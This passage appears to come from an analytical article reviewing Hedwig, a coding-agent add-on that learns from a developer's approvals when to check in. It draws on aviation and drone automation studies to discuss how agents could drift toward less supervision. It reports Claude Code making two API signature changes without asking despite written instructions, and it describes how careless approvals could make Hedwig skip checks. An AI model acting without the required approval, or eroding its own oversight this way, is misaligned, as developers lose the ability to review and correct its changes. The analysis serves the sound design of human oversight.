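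The demonstration ends before Hedwig edits service.py without asking. A simplified classifier shows how it could reach that point. Suppose z starts at −2 for a small edit to this file and rises by 0.5 with each earlier approval:

| Earlier approvals | Score | What Hedwig does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.12 | Stops and asks |
| 1 | 0.18 | Stops and asks |
| 2 | 0.27 | Edits and flags |
| 5 | 0.62 | Edits and flags |
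| 9 | 0.92 | Edits without a flag |

The other features still affect the score. If a riskier type of change lowers z by 2, a small edit of that type scores only 0.18 even after five approvals, so Hedwig asks about it. If each refusal lowers z by 1.5, two refusals after five approvals reduce the score for a small edit from 0.62 to 0.08, and Hedwig starts asking again.

### A test with 11 edits and no developers

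Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two similar tasks, which required 11 write operations in total. They invented two developers and trained Hedwig on 20 decisions from each, repeated three times. The cautious developer refused every change to the API, the data model or the configuration, and approved everything else. The permissive one approved 19 of the 20 actions and refused only a very large reorganisation of the code.

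For comparison, Claude Code received the same preferences in written instructions. Another model, Claude Opus 4.7, judged which operations each developer would want to approve. It chose none for the permissive developer and four for the cautious one: two new public functions and two later changes to their signatures (the inputs a function takes and what it returns).

| Agent | Cautious developer: required check-ins made | Cautious developer: extra check-ins | Permissive developer: unnecessary check-ins |
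|---|---|---|---|
| Hedwig | 4 of 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Code with written rules | 2 of 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Code without rules | 0 of 4 | 0 | 0 |

Claude Code didn't ask before making the two signature changes, even though its instructions told it to. One run is enough to show that a model can ignore a written preference, which is a good reason to enforce important rules outside the model. Claude Code's ask rules, described earlier, can do this, but the test didn't include them. It also left out Claude Code's ordinary permission prompts, on the grounds that they don't depend on what the developer prefers.

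The test is much weaker evidence that learning from approvals works. An agent that catches only half of the required check-ins would still catch all four about one time in 16. Hedwig's two invented histories were almost opposites, yet the total number of check-ins only changed from six to four. Hedwig also treats API changes as risky from the start, so it might have caught all four without any training. The most useful comparison would have been with a version of Hedwig that hadn't learned from any approvals.

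The cautious developer was also unusually easy to learn from. Real people approve some API changes and refuse others, for reasons that the 13 features may not capture. Shukla and colleagues call the evaluation illustrative and plan a study with live users.

One of the learned weights seems to change in the wrong direction. Increasing a weight is supposed to make its feature count more towards automatic approval. But in a separate exercise with invented developers, the weight for risky types of change rose by 0.24 for the cautious developer and fell by 0.33 for the permissive one. Taken literally, this means that refusing API changes made Hedwig more likely to approve them. Perhaps Hedwig codes the feature the other way round, but a developer who inspected these numbers could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

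The Hedwig paper argues that a missed check-in is worse than an extra one, which takes about two seconds. In that time, a developer may be able to click a button, but not read an API change and decide whether it is right. If approvals really are that quick, Hedwig shouldn't learn much from them.

### Training the model to follow preferences

In *Training Proactive and Personalized LLM Agents*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) trained the model itself to follow users' preferences about being asked questions, rather than adding a classifier around it. They wrote 20 preferences for simulated users, such as never asking or asking only at the start, and kept eight of them out of the training. The reward combined scores for completing the task, asking questions that were easy to answer, and following the user's preference. In a task about finding the code that a bug fix should change, the trained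 model followed the preference in 89 percent of the sessions in which it asked something, compared with 69 percent before training. When they rewarded only task success, the figure fell to 57 percent, so training only for task success can make an agent worse at following users' preferences. In a separate study, 33 people rated the trained model 3.75 overall, compared with 3.45 for the original and 3.79 for GPT-5, although some complained of too many or too generic questions. Later work covers preferences closer to Hedwig's. *PrefIx* (2026) includes users who want to confirm every action and users who want the agent to act automatically, and *AcCoRD* (2026) evaluates agents with users whose preferences change.

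### When an approval doesn't mean agreement

Hedwig treats an approval as evidence that the developer is happy with that kind of change. But if she clicked without reading, as people often do when they face many prompts, Hedwig will ask her less often about changes she has never examined, and she will have even fewer chances to notice a bad one.

The update rule can make this worse, because the approvals that Hedwig predicted were least likely shift its weights the most. A careless click approving a change that looked too risky to make without asking can therefore shift the weights much more than one approving a documentation edit, which barely affects them.

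Hedwig also treats an approval rate of 90 percent or more as a sign that the developer wants fewer check-ins, and then skips the checkpoint for low-risk plans. Claude Code's users approve more than 90 percent of their permission prompts, so a typical user would meet that threshold whether or not she reads the prompts.

Some of Hedwig's other signals are better. It records how carefully the developer reviews changes, and its report counts "deliberate approvals" separately. However, Shukla and colleagues don't explain how Hedwig recognises a deliberate approval, and none of the classifier features they name measures how carefully the developer considered one. Review time would be an unreliable measure, because a developer who takes three minutes may have gone to make coffee, and an expert may need only five seconds for a change she knows well.

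Refusals and corrections are stronger evidence than approvals because they take some effort. A developer who rewrites part of a plan has almost certainly read it. Test failures can also make Hedwig more cautious, no matter what the developer clicked, but they won't help with a change that passes every test but isn't what she wanted.

Using the model's own confidence may do more harm than good. In the demonstration, the weight on confidence increased by 0.51, more than any other, so Hedwig became more willing to let an action through when the model's confidence was high. Kaddour and colleagues found that coding models can be very confident in patches that don't work, so an overconfident model could end up with less supervision.

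The fixed rules are the best protection because careless approvals can't weaken them. If a developer has forbidden edits to the production configuration, quickly approving a hundred other actions won't change that. Hedwig also keeps the plan checkpoint for security-sensitive files, files with little history of trust and projects in strict mode, even for developers who approve nearly everything. But a developer has to think of a hard constraint before she needs it, and Hedwig doesn't yet consider whether a change is reversible. Its classifier predicts whether she would approve an action but doesn't estimate how much damage a wrong approval would do.

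Shukla and colleagues suggest giving recent decisions more weight so that Hedwig can keep up with changing preferences. This could make the problem of inattention worse, because the most recent approvals in a long session come from a tired developer. It might be better to count an approval fully only if later events support it, for example if she keeps the code after reviewing it and doesn't report a problem.

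### Should the user or the system set the level?

*Optimizing Adaptive Automation in Aviation* (Vogl, D'Alessandro and colleagues, 2024) describes the main trade-off between adaptable and adaptive systems. In an adaptable system, the pilot sets the level of automation. This keeps her in control, but it gives her an extra task when she may already have too much to do. An adaptive system sets the level for her, but she needs to understand what it is doing and be able to override it. Hedwig's classifier is adaptive, while its hard constraints and revoke command are adaptable.

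Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues found in *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System* that choosing when to use automation can be tiring. Students did three flight-like tasks at once, one of which the computer could take over. In one experiment, the computer took over that task and handed it back according to the student's brain activity. In the other, students pressed a button to get ten seconds of automation. Performance didn't differ significantly between the two systems, but students reported about 20 percent less mental workload with the brain-based one. Most students with the button hardly used it, and spent only about 7 percent of the time under automation.

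The button was particularly demanding to use because its effect ended after ten seconds. A permission mode stays on until the developer changes it, so she has to think about it much less often. The workload result is therefore a better argument against asking people to adjust an agent constantly than against letting them choose its settings.

*Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles* (Ruff and Calhoun, 2013) summarises an experiment in which each participant supervised several simulated drones under both systems. When participants themselves set the level of automation for image analysis, they took slightly longer over the images but were slightly better at noticing changes in a separate task. Ruff and Calhoun suggest that making the choice kept them alert. If so, a coding agent that quietly takes over the choice could save its user some effort but also make her less attentive.

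Highly extraverted participants tended to choose the highest level, at which the system acted unless they vetoed its recommendation, while less extraverted participants chose one that required their consent. A system that adapted only to how well they performed would not have accounted for this preference. Hedwig has an advantage because it is designed to learn what the person wants.

Hedwig could have the same problem as an adaptive system in their earlier experiments. That system raised the level of automation when people performed badly and lowered it when they performed well. But people performed better with more automation, which made the criteria for lowering the level harder to meet, so the system tended to keep it high. The researchers then made it easier to lower the level than to raise it, which kept people more involved.

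Hedwig could drift in the same direction for a different reason. Once it stops asking about a type of edit, the developer has fewer opportunities to refuse one, so Hedwig gets less evidence that it should start asking again. She can revoke its permission, but only if she notices that something is wrong. Hedwig could counter the drift by requiring more evidence to stop asking than to start again, and by occasionally asking about an edit it would normally let through. Vogl and colleagues similarly recommend that pilots periodically take manual control to stay engaged.

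Fine adjustments can also confuse people. In other drone experiments that Ruff and Calhoun describe, participants did better when two consecutive tasks had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other wasn't. When the levels differed, they may have lost track of which parts they had to do themselves. Hedwig's behaviour can vary with the file, the type of change and the history of approvals, so a developer may wrongly assume that it will ask before an important edit, and learn otherwise only from the session summary afterwards.

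Wider reviews don't settle whether the user or the system should control the level of automation. *Teaming With Technology* (Johnson, 2025) combined 35 studies and found that changing the level of automation during a task improved performance by about 0.35 standard deviations and reduced workload by about 0.50, compared with fixed automation or manual work. But its criteria allowed both user-initiated and system-initiated changes, so these averages can't show which is better. Johnson also found that systems responding to the user's performance had the smallest and least consistent benefits, and that users trusted a system more appropriately when it made its actions and reasons clear.

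Giving people a choice doesn't necessarily help them either. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), people who could choose how much information an automated adviser gave about its reasoning used its advice no more accurately than people with a fixed setting.

All these studies used simulations of operators' tasks rather than programming, and none of the systems learned a person's preferences from approvals. They still suggest that an agent like Hedwig could start asking more often on its own, because an extra question does limited harm, but get the developer's agreement before it asks less. For example, after nine approvals it could tell her that it plans to stop asking about small edits to service.py, and show her what those nine edits changed. She might also click "yes" to this without reading it, but she would at least know that Hedwig had stopped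 asking.
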